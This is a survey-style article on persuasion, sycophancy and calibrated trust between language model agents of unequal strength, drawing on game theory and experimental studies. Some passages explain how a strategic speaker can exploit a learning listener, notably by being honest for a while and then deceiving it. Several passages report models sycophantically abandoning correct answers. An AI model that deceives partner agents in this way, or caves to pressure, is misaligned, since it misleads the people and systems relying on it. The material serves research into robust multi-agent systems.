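# Persuasion and trust between stronger and weaker language model agents

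## What it means for one agent to persuade or trust another

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work over several steps, exchanging messages with other agents or using tools. Developers increasingly make agents work together. For example, one agent writes code and another reviews it, or one bargains for a buyer and another for a seller. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so the agents in one system often differ considerably in ability. Researchers therefore ask whether a stronger agent can persuade a weaker one to accept a belief or a deal, and whether agents learn from repeated interactions how much to rely on each partner.

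Suppose a small model answers a trivia question by saying that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931. A much larger model objects that the year was 1998, when Rolls-Royce supposedly bought the car division of Vickers and Bentley with it. The small model should keep 1931 as its final answer, because it is correct. Apart from the difference in size, this exchange comes from a sample dialogue in Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal's *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). In another dialogue from the paper, an agent insists that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and its partner points to Martin Peters's goal in the 78th minute. This time the agent should change its answer. The two cases are hard for the listener to tell apart, because in both a confident partner offers a different answer and a plausible reason for it.

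### Strength, persuasion and reliance

An agent counts as stronger than another when its model scores higher on general tests of ability, though studies measure strength differently. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, rank their models by a mathematics benchmark, while Stengel-Eskin and colleagues pair a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) with one of 70 billion. These measures reflect average performance, so a stronger model can still be wrong on a particular question.

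Researchers in this literature define persuasion purely by behaviour, so the definition does not depend on whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the persuadee first answers a question, the persuader sends a message arguing for a different answer, and the persuadee answers again. The attempt succeeds only if the new answer is the one the persuader argued for. A persuadee that switches to a third answer or refuses to reply does not count as persuaded. The persuasion rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

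Susceptibility is how readily a persuadee changes its position in response to arguments, regardless of who makes them. A high persuasion rate between two agents may reflect a skilled persuader or a susceptible persuadee. To tell which, an experimenter has to keep one agent fixed and vary the other.

Trust concerns what an agent does with a partner's work. Reliance means acting on the partner's work or word without checking it, while verification means spending money, time or steps to check. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches the partner's actual reliability, the harm an error would do and the effort checking takes. Persuasion and reliance can each occur without the other. An agent that merges a partner's code unread relies on the partner without having heard any argument, and a fully persuaded agent may still run the tests.

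### Why yielding is often right

A stronger partner is right more often, so a weaker agent that never yields misses useful corrections. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two Llama models discuss yes/no commonsense questions. Alone, the smaller model was right 68.0% of the time and the larger 74.5%. After discussion, the smaller reached 78.7% and the larger 78.2%, both above the 74.5% the smaller model would have scored by copying its partner's first answers. When the larger model spoke first, the smaller gained less, from 66.7% to 72.2%. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debates between Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on causal reasoning, likewise found that when the two disagreed, debate turned wrong answers into right ones far more often than the reverse.

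The case for simply deferring to the larger model is weaker than these gains suggest. If the two Llama models made their errors independently, the larger would be right in only about 58% of their disagreements, because a gap of six or seven points still leaves many questions that only the smaller model gets right.

An agent can err by accepting harmful persuasion, which moves it away from a correct answer, or by resisting helpful persuasion, which moves it towards one. A test that counts only one of these errors can mislead. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a balanced test in which half the dialogues push the model from a correct answer to a wrong one and half do the reverse. Mistral-7B, a small open model, kept its correct answer in 25.3% of the first half and accepted the correction in 65.6% of the second. After training on examples of resistance alone, the figures were 64.7% and 22.4%.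 This was a large improvement in resistance, but accuracy over the whole set fell from 45.4% to 43.6%. Both scores are below the 50% that an agent would get by never changing its answer, or by always changing it, which shows that the model could not tell the two cases apart.

The same caution applies to a persuasion rate reported on its own. On factual questions, Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the persuadee started with the correct answer, so their rate for those questions measures only harmful persuasion.

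### How far should a listener move?

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. Suppose a listener is 60% sure that the answer to a yes/no question is yes, and a peer says no. Assume that the peer is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and that its errors are unrelated to the listener's.

The disagreement can arise in two ways. Either the listener is right and the peer is wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or the listener is wrong and the peer is right, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Given the disagreement, the listener's confidence in its own answer should be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, so it should switch to the peer's answer.

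Now let the peer be right only 55% of the time. The two products become 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the new confidence is 0.27 / 0.49, about 55%. The listener should keep its answer and be slightly less sure of it. In general, if c is the listener's confidence and r the peer's reliability, the new confidence is

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

which falls below one half exactly when r is greater than c. On a yes/no question, then, a listener that hears only the peer's verdict should switch when the peer is more reliable than the listener is confident.

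If the peer may be lying, r changes. Suppose the peer works out the right answer 90% of the time but, at random, states the opposite of its conclusion 25% of the time. Its statements are then right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the listener's confidence drops only to 39%. If the peer lies more than 37.5% of the time, the listener should keep its own answer.

| The peer | How often its statement is right | Listener's confidence after disagreement |
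|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 90% of the time | 90% | 14% |
| Honest, right 55% of the time | 55% | 55% |
| Works out the answer 90% of the time, lies a quarter of the time | 70% | 39% |
| As above, lies half the time | 50% | 60% |
| As above, always lies | 10% | 93% |
| Argues against whatever the listener holds | depends on the listener | 60% |

The last row matters for interpreting persuasion experiments because many of them, including that of Zhao and colleagues, assign the persuader its position. A persuader told to argue the other side would disagree in any case, so the listener learns nothing from the disagreement, and only the content of the argument could justify a change of mind. Unlike the liars in the table, real liars also choose when to lie, a problem that formal models of strategic speakers address.

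Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran almost exactly this example as an experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two figures was the latitude of a city. They then told it which figure another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked, and asked for a final answer. When Gemma could not see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

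By the rule above, the model should have switched only when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. Instead, it switched half the time when its confidence was 77%, 92% and 96% for advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, respectively. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question does no better than chance, yet the model still tended to follow it unless it was more than 77% sure. Showing the model its own first answer cut switching from 85% of trials to 39%, so the same model could appear to switch too readily or too rarely depending on the layout of the prompt. The adviser was fictitious and offered no argument, and newer models may behave differently.

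The listener's 60% is also hard to obtain. A model can state its confidence in words, or a researcher can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that the internal probabilities follow the evidence, while the stated figure mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. The two models in *CRAwDAD* were generally as confident when wrong as when right. Such an agent has no reliable number to put into the formula, however well it knows its partner.

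### Persuasion, sycophancy and conformity

An agent that changes its answer has not necessarily been persuaded. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user to please them, and conformity is agreeing with a group because the group holds that view. Persuasion, in the strict sense, works through the argument in a message. These terms are used loosely. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), for instance, discusses "inter-agent sycophancy" with no user involved. The distinction still matters because the tendencies need not occur together. In its survey of earlier work, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one study in which larger models agreed with users more and another in which larger models better resisted their peers' answers.

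One way to separate the causes is to keep an opinion fixed and change who holds it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome, then asked again after mentioning that a named third person expected it, and again after the user claimed to expect it. A rational listener may treat either opinion as evidence, so only the extra shift for the user is sycophantic. In GPT-4o-mini, the third person's opinion raised the odds by a factor of about 1.4, and the user's added only another 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the third person had almost no effect and the user nearly doubled the odds, but both models would have seemed sycophantic if only their response to users had been measured.

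A model may also give way to a user because it was unsure of its own answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answer to each question up to 100 times to see how certain it was, then had a user suggest a different, wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave way 7% of the time when all its samples had agreed and 77% when they had not. On medical diagnosis, Qwen 2.5 32B gave way 49% of the time even when its samples were unanimous. The Llama result is roughly what we would expect from a listener that follows Bayes' rule and assumes users are somewhat informed. The Qwen result is much harder to justify, although unanimous samples can still be wrong.

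Agreement within a group is even weaker evidence. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three copies of a model that debated questions with three copies that reconsidered the same questions without seeing each other's answers. The second group was needed as a control because models change some answers when they reconsider them, even without debate. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Three matching answers after a debate are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence, since the copies influenced each other.

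### Where the reliability figure comes from

The result in the worked example depended entirely on r, the peer's reliability, which the agent cannot learn from the peer's message because even a liar can claim to be right 90% of the time. How far the agent should be persuaded therefore depends on its trust in the peer, meaning its estimate of r, and only a track record or a check can justify that estimate.

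Models respond to information about a peer's status and record. Batra and colleagues attached a short description to a peer's message, calling its source a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In three small open models, changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by between 1.8 and 6.7. Changing the status to professor multiplied them by at most 2.2, and hardly mattered in two of the models. It is sensible for the record to matter more than the status. However, the prompt simply stated the record, so the experiment shows that models weigh a record they are given. It doesn't test whether they can compile one from experience.

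The listener can get the missing information by running a check, but each check has a penalty. In the worked example, a listener that follows the 90% peer still has a 14% chance of being wrong, and one that keeps its own answer against the 55% peer has a 45% chance. Suppose a mistake loses 10 points and a check always reveals the truth. Checking then prevents an average loss of 1.4 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so if each check deducts 3 points, the listener should check only in the second case. If a mistake loses 100 points, it should check in both.

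Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, turn this reasoning into a definition: reliance is calibrated when the agent picks the action with the lowest expected total cost, given what it has seen of its partner. The total accounts for what the agent will learn from the action for use in later decisions. An agent learns about its partner by delegating a task and seeing the result, but not by doing the task itself. Under this definition, checking too much is as much an error as relying blindly. In one of their scenarios, a trial of a junior source costs 0.30 and reduces later expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models they tested chose the trial.

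Theoretical work on persuasion covers what a skilled speaker can achieve against a listener that knows the speaker's motives. One-to-one and training experiments measure which agents persuade which others and whether developers can change this, and researchers compare tests to see whether the measurements agree. Work on groups, markets and deployed agents adds group pressure and financial incentives. To study trust, researchers use repeated games with costly checks, scores that agents update as outcomes arrive, and studies of how agents model one another and adapt over time.

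## What theory predicts when a skilled speaker faces a less skilled listener

A speaker with something to gain, unlike the randomly lying peer in the worked examples, chooses when to mislead, and a sensible listener expects it to. Economists have modelled this situation for more than forty years and have derived exact limits on what the speaker can achieve. Their models have no variable for how well the speaker argues, so applying them to agents of unequal ability requires working out where in the models greater ability could enter.

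### Cheap talk

Suppose a specialist agent knows how much computing time a job needs, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and asks a coordinator for a budget. The coordinator wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the specialist always wants 0.1 more. Economists call this cheap talk, because the specialist can send any message without penalty and the coordinator cannot check it.

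Exact requests cannot work here. If the coordinator believed them, the specialist would add 0.1 to each. A coordinator that knew this would subtract 0.1, the specialist would add more, and the figures would soon convey no information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that less precise messages can still convey information. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist.

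With a bias of 0.1, two messages can carry meaning. The specialist says "small" when the need is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above, and the coordinator grants the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A specialist whose job needs 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The boundary is 0.3 because a specialist with exactly that need would like 0.4, halfway between the two grants. If each side's loss grows with the square of its error, N messages can carry meaning only when the bias b satisfies 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

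| Speaker's bias | Most messages that can carry meaning | Coordinator's typical error (root mean square) | Typical error if it grants every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The last column describes a gullible coordinator that grants whatever the specialist asks for, up to the maximum of 1. It does better than the rational coordinator in every row, because the rational one's suspicion makes precise messages impossible. A weak listener that believes a mildly biased expert may therefore lose little. When the two sides' interests are fully opposed, however, a listener that still believed the speaker could lose every time. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium in that case leaves both sides exactly as well off as if the messages were meaningless.

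Two agents can settle on a code even less informative than the limited one in the table, which is the most their interests permit. Lecture notes from Columbia University state the theorem in a form that also allows equilibria with any smaller number of messages, down to one in which the listener ignores everything. A more eloquent specialist with the same bias would face the same limits.

### Bayesian persuasion

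A speaker can do much better if it can commit itself in advance. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows how the investigation was designed.

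Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because the 0.3 probability of guilt is below the 0.5 she needs to convict. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, just enough to convict, and an unflagged one is certainly innocent. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

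The judge's beliefs are correct at every step. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3, the probability she started with. Bayes' rule requires only that average, so the prosecutor can choose how her beliefs spread around it, and he puts as many cases as he can exactly at the threshold for conviction.

The judge isn't harmed on average either. She is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, or 70 out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. A rational listener can never lose on average by receiving information, because the listener could always ignore it. But the judge's errors change from freeing 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones.

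The example depends heavily on the prosecutor's duty to report honestly. Without it, he would say whatever led to a conviction, whether or not the defendant was guilty. His words would then carry no information, and a rational judge would acquit everyone.

| What the judge receives | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Claims she cannot check, which she rationally ignores | 0% | 70% |
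| The full truth | 30% | 100% |
| The investigation that suits the prosecutor best | 60% | 70% |
| Claims she cannot check, which she believes | 100% | 30% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the speaker more than this one. So even the most skilled prosecutor cannot convict more than 60% of defendants if the judge reasons correctly. Greater access to evidence can help him reach that limit. He would convict nobody if the best available tests could never raise the judge's probability of guilt above 0.45.

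The ceiling also depends on the listener's standard of proof. If the prior probability of guilt is p and the judge convicts when she thinks the probability is at least t, the prosecutor can get up to a share p/t of defendants convicted, as long as p is below t. If the judge could bind herself to convict only at 0.9, the prosecutor would have to flag far fewer innocent people. Convictions would fall to 33% of defendants, and the judge would be right 97% of the time. So a listener that cannot match the speaker's skill may still protect itself with a strict, fixed rule, if good evidence exists and the speaker knows the rule.

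### Listeners that learn from experience

The listeners discussed so far already know how the speaker behaves. An agent in a long series of interactions has to learn this from outcomes, and some ways of learning leave it open to exploitation.

Game theorists judge learners by their regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned by playing the single best action, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, in all the rounds where it was played, with the best alternative for those rounds. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret per round also shrinks towards zero.

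A mean-based learner almost always chooses an action that would have earned the highest, or nearly the highest, total payoff over all past rounds. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, and they can have large swap regret. In a persuasion game, a mean-based listener keeps separate totals for each signal it receives.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a learner facing an opponent that plans ahead. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the planner could earn per round by announcing a strategy and sticking to it while a rational opponent responds. In the courtroom example, it corresponds to the 60% conviction rate. The planner can earn almost the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

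Whether the planner can earn more than it would against a rational opponent depends on the learner and the game. Deng and colleagues show that in the long run it cannot if the learner has no swap regret. The same is true against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. But they construct a game with three actions in which the planner averages about 1 per round against a mean-based learner, compared with 0 against a rational opponent.

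*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends these results to persuasion. The speaker makes no binding promise, but it can use the same signalling rule in every round while the listener learns from outcomes what each signal means. The speaker can then get close to the payoff it would have with commitment. A prosecutor limited to bare claims, with no legal duty to report honestly, could thus move from 0% to nearly 60% convictions if the judge found out the truth after each case and learned from it.

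A speaker can also build a track record in order to abuse it. Lin and Chen prove this with an abstract game that we can read as trading advice. Each round, the price rises or falls with equal probability, and only the speaker knows which. The listener sells, buys or holds. Each cell gives the speaker's payoff and then the listener's, where 0.04 stands for a small positive number.

| | Sell | Buy | Hold |
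|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls | 0, 0.04 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Price rises | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The speaker profits only when the listener holds and the price rises. A rational listener holds only if a rise is no more likely than a fall, and then the speaker's average payoff is at most 0.

In a 1,000-round example with a mean-based listener, the speaker is honest for the first 500 rounds, saying "down" before a fall and "up" before a rise. The listener learns to sell and buy accordingly, and the speaker earns roughly nothing. From round 501, the speaker says "down" before every rise and uses a new word, "flat", before every fall. At that point, the listener's total for selling on "down" is 250 × 0.04 = 10, and the next ten "down" rounds bring it to zero. Its total for buying on "down" is −250 and rises by 1 with each "down" round, so it reaches zero only at the end. Holding, at 0, looks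 best for about 240 rounds, and the speaker earns 2 in each. The listener soon learns to sell on "flat", but the speaker loses almost nothing as a result. The speaker finishes with roughly 480 points, or nearly 0.5 per round.

This listener has almost no regret, since no single response to "down" would have earned it more than 0 over the whole run. Its swap regret is large, because buying would have earned 1 in each of those 240 rounds in which it held, a mistake that a no-swap-regret learner would have corrected.

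Lin and Chen's own proof has a small flaw here. It uses "up" instead of a third signal for the falls in the second half, so the listener keeps buying. By the paper's payoff table, the speaker then loses 2 each time, which would cancel the gain, but the proof counts this loss as 0. Using the third signal avoids the problem, and the theorem holds.

No-swap-regret learning does not always protect the listener. Lin and Chen's cap applies only when the listener has no private information, and they cite earlier work in which a planner exploits no-swap-regret learners that have private information, such as bidders in an auction who know their own valuations. However, a listener that can only accept or refuse, and that learns separately for each signal, should be safe from this exploitation, by Deng and colleagues' argument for two actions.

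With the algorithms that Lin and Chen describe, the guaranteed gap between the speaker's payoff and the commitment payoff shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These worst-case guarantees are of little use for predicting what happens between two agents that meet twenty times.

A speaker's computing ability could matter most when the speaker plans against a learner. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove a limit on planners that know a mean-based learner's rule exactly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan. The theorem concerns the hardest games, so a stronger agent could still find better plans than a weaker one in ordinary games.

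A planner may also have to discover its best commitment through play, which can be slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which this takes exponentially many rounds in the number of actions against mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners instead of one, in which the planner is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value.

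### Where language models break the assumptions

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor and the judge start from the same probability of guilt. Two language model agents may not, because they may have different training data, prompts and documents, and neither may know what the other believes. A strategy designed for one prior can then fail. If the judge's prior is 0.2 instead of 0.3, she is only 37% sure that a flagged defendant is guilty, so she acquits everyone. The prosecutor could persuade judges with either prior by flagging just a quarter of the innocent defendants, but a judge with a prior of 0.3 would then convict 47.5% of defendants instead of 60%.

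Economists have relaxed this assumption in several ways. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* covers parties that start from different beliefs. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor does not know the prior probability of guilt. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the listener has outside sources that the speaker cannot see or control, much like an agent with a search tool. The paper's algorithm lets the speaker learn to persuade such a listener over many rounds, so private sources do not make a listener immune to persuasion.

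Commitment is less common among language models. An agent usually has the facts before it writes, and nothing binds it to a reporting rule. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use Bayesian persuasion to test and train models, but their training set-up is closer to cheap talk, because the speaker sees the true state before it writes its message and the listener gets no description of the speaker's rule. Developers could create real commitment by fixing the rule in software and showing it to the listener, or by making the evidence checkable. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker may even withhold results without changing the outcome, as long as the listener knows how the investigation works and can verify whatever the speaker reports.

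The listener avoids harm in these models because it is assumed to update its beliefs correctly. Small errors in updating matter little in a single round. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) finds that, in games that meet a certain condition, what the speaker can gain barely changes when the listener's responses are only approximately optimal. For example, a judge whose estimates of the probability of guilt were always 0.05 too high would convict 67% of defendants instead of 60%.

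Large departures from Bayesian inference can leave a listener worse off than if she had ignored the speaker. Cheng and You cite studies in which language models approximate Bayesian inference, but the Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues tested updated about 2.6 times as much as it should have when advice opposed its view. Suppose a judge overreacted by that factor, measured in probability. Evidence that should raise her belief that a defendant is guilty from 0.30 to 0.377 would raise it to 0.5, enough to convict. A prosecutor who knew this could get about 80% of defendants convicted. The judge would then be right only about half the time, compared with 70% if she ignored him and acquitted everyone.

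The learning results also assume that the listener follows some stable rule for turning past outcomes into choices. An agent that starts each conversation with an empty memory does not learn, and only experiments on repeated games can show what rule, if any, other agents follow.

### Where eloquence could matter

In all of these models, a message's effect depends only on how often the speaker sends it in each state of the world. If two messages are equally likely in every state, they have the same effect, even if one is a polished essay and the other a single word. Kamenica (2019) accordingly defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information to people who understand how that information is generated. So a stronger agent's advantage would have to come from knowing more, being able to commit, or predicting how its listener learns and planning around it.

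The theory leaves out one legitimate use of eloquence, which is to show a listener what follows from information it already has. An ideal Bayesian listener has already drawn every such conclusion, so a valid proof would teach it nothing. A weak language model has not, and a clear explanation from a stronger model can show it a step it missed. A fallacy written equally well might persuade it just as much. If a stronger model persuades better than a weaker one when both have the same facts and an experimenter has assigned their positions, the extra persuasion comes from the listener's failure to draw every conclusion itself. The theory cannot predict how large this effect will be or whether it will help the listener.

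## One-to-one experiments that vary the strength of persuader and persuadee

Economic theory leaves open how much a well-made argument adds when both agents have the same facts. Researchers have measured this by having pairs of language models try to persuade each other, but results from a single pair are hard to interpret. Suppose a strong model persuades a weak one in 60% of attempts, while the weak model persuades the strong one in 20%. The difference could mean that the strong model argues better or that the weak model is easily persuaded by anyone.

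### Separating the two roles

The two explanations predict different results when each model argues with a copy of itself.

| Pairing | If only the persuadee matters | If only the persuader matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strong persuades weak | 60% | 60% |
| Weak persuades strong | 20% | 20% |
| Strong persuades strong | 20% | 60% |
| Weak persuades weak | 60% | 20% |

In a crossed design, every model plays both persuader and listener against every other model. Each model then has an average result as persuader across all listeners, and an average result as listener across all persuaders. If the listener averages differ more between models than the persuader averages do, susceptibility varies more than persuasive ability.

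*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) describes an early experiment that paired eight models as persuader and persuadee, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small Llama and Mistral models. Each persuadee chose between two actions in each of 100 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. The persuader then argued for the other action in a four-turn conversation, with at most 75 words per message.

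Susceptibility varied far more across the eight models than persuasive ability did. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choice in almost half the dilemmas, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. The main measure, the average change in the probability of choosing an action, counted movement in either direction, so random variation could inflate it. To check for this, Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B argue with Claude 3 Haiku about dilemmas with a clear answer. The average change was 0.06, compared with 0.49 for the ambiguous dilemmas. Random variation was therefore not the main cause of the change in the ambiguous dilemmas, and even the most susceptible model resisted persuasion when it had good grounds for its choice.

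The 75-word limit may have hidden some differences between persuaders, since it left little room for a complex argument. The link between susceptibility and model size was also unclear. The largest models were the least susceptible, but Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Haiku, the most susceptible model.

### Which models give way

Weaker models are easier to persuade on factual questions. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, three of them with reasoning mode both on and off, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The persuader sent one message arguing for a wrong answer to a question that the persuadee had answered correctly. For almost every persuader, persuasion rates rose as the persuadee's mathematics score fell. Turning on the persuadee's reasoning mode lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points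 when the persuadee saw only the persuader's argument, and by 10.4 points when it also saw the persuader's thinking text.

Some of this extra yielding may be reasonable, because a weak model's correct answers include more lucky guesses. A model that knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest would get 62.5% right, and a fifth of those correct answers would be guesses. A model that knows 85% of the answers would get about 89% right, and only 4% of those would be guesses. A model loses nothing by abandoning a guess, so the first model should yield more often even if both weigh arguments equally well.

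Testing models with both helpful and harmful persuasion can show whether a weak model is also worse at telling the two apart. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) exposed nine models to three turns of persuasion, either away from a correct answer or towards one. These are the results for three of them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Persuadee | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
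|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 96% | 25 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

The Llama model followed almost any argument, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the argument was sound. GPT-4o gave up half of its correct answers, but it accepted good arguments much more often than bad ones. Its resistance was less selective on a set of safety questions, where it abandoned only 12% of its correct answers but also accepted only 26% of the corrections. On the same questions, Llama abandoned 94% of its correct answers and accepted 72% of the corrections.

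On matters of opinion, a model's weakness is much less closely linked to how readily it yields. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, crossed five models as persuaders and persuadees in conversations where the persuader sent up to four messages, and added two older Claude models in a version where it sent only one. The claims were 961 matters of opinion, such as whether to allow the sale of lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. The persuadee first stated its view and rated its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argued for the claim, whatever its own view. To keep the comparison fair, each persuadee's opening statement on a claim was the same for every persuader.

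The score for each conversation is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If a persuadee moves from 2 to 4, it has moved two of the three available steps, so the persuader scores 0.67. If agreement falls, the score is negative. A smaller change can score higher than a larger one. Moving a persuadee from "support" to "completely support" scores 1.0, while moving one from "completely oppose" to "support" scores 0.75.

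After a single argument about a matter of opinion, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the more capable models tested, was the most easily persuaded, and GPT-4o was among the most resistant. In the longer conversations, Claude 3 Haiku was persuaded most, and GPT-4o was persuaded more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With false claims, the two GPT models were again the most resistant, and GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant than Llama 3.3 70B. So a model's susceptibility on one kind of claim poorly predicted its susceptibility on another.

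The ratings are not always reliable. In one conversation, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B argued to another that swallowing watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in the stomach. The persuadee ended by completely supporting the statement, saying it was a useful teaching joke if followed by the facts. To detect such cases, Bozdag and colleagues also asked persuadees to choose their position from a list of written options. On false claims, the choice agreed with the rating 92% of the time for GPT-4o but only 69% for Llama 3.3 70B, so the real gap in resistance between these two models may be smaller than the gap in their ratings. Some of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent changes of mind were probably noise, because it gave varying ratings when asked repeatedly for its view of a claim. Its most common rating matched its opening rating for only 16% of claims, compared with 57% to 75% for the other four models.

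A comparison of newer models by developer also gives no evidence that weaker ones yield more on contested topics. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion to pension reform. A model posing as a human user argued one side for five turns, and in a separate conversation another simulated user argued the opposite side. The table gives the share of topics on which the assistant ended up agreeing with both users.

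| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 37% | Haiku 4.5: 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 76% | GPT-5.4-mini: 66% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 87% | Gemini 3.1 Flash: 87% |
| Maritaca AI | Sabiá-4: 92% | Sabiazinho-4: 79% |

The smaller model did not yield more in any pair. The gaps for OpenAI and Maritaca AI are only four or five of the 38 topics each, so they are weak evidence that smaller models resist better. The Anthropic gap is 11 topics. Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant of all 13 assistants, although Claude 3 Haiku, an earlier model in the same line, had been the most susceptible in Huang and colleagues' grid and in Bozdag and colleagues' long conversations about opinions. The tests differ, but this reversal is hard to explain by size, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

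### How much the persuader adds

Bozdag and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective persuaders, and both did 30% better than Claude 3 Haiku. Larger models generally persuaded better, although GPT-4o-mini came close to the larger ones. In a later round with newer models, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that larger models are generally more persuasive, though targeted training narrows the gap.

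The ranking of persuaders was steadier than the ranking of persuadees. It stayed much the same in short and long conversations, and for opinions and false claims. However, a strong persuadee sometimes talked a weak persuader out of the claim it was supposed to defend. The persuadee then reported agreeing with the persuader's new position, but its agreement fell sharply when the final prompt reminded it of the original claim. Bozdag and colleagues think this explains why Claude 3 Haiku seemed unexpectedly persuasive with false claims. If so, the ratings understate the advantage of strong persuaders on those claims.

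In Zhao and colleagues' grid, by contrast, the choice of persuader made little difference. Persuasion rates did not obviously decline as the persuader's mathematics score fell, either on MMLU questions or on matters of opinion. Having the persuader think before writing did not reliably help either. When it kept that thinking private, the persuasion rate on MMLU changed by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

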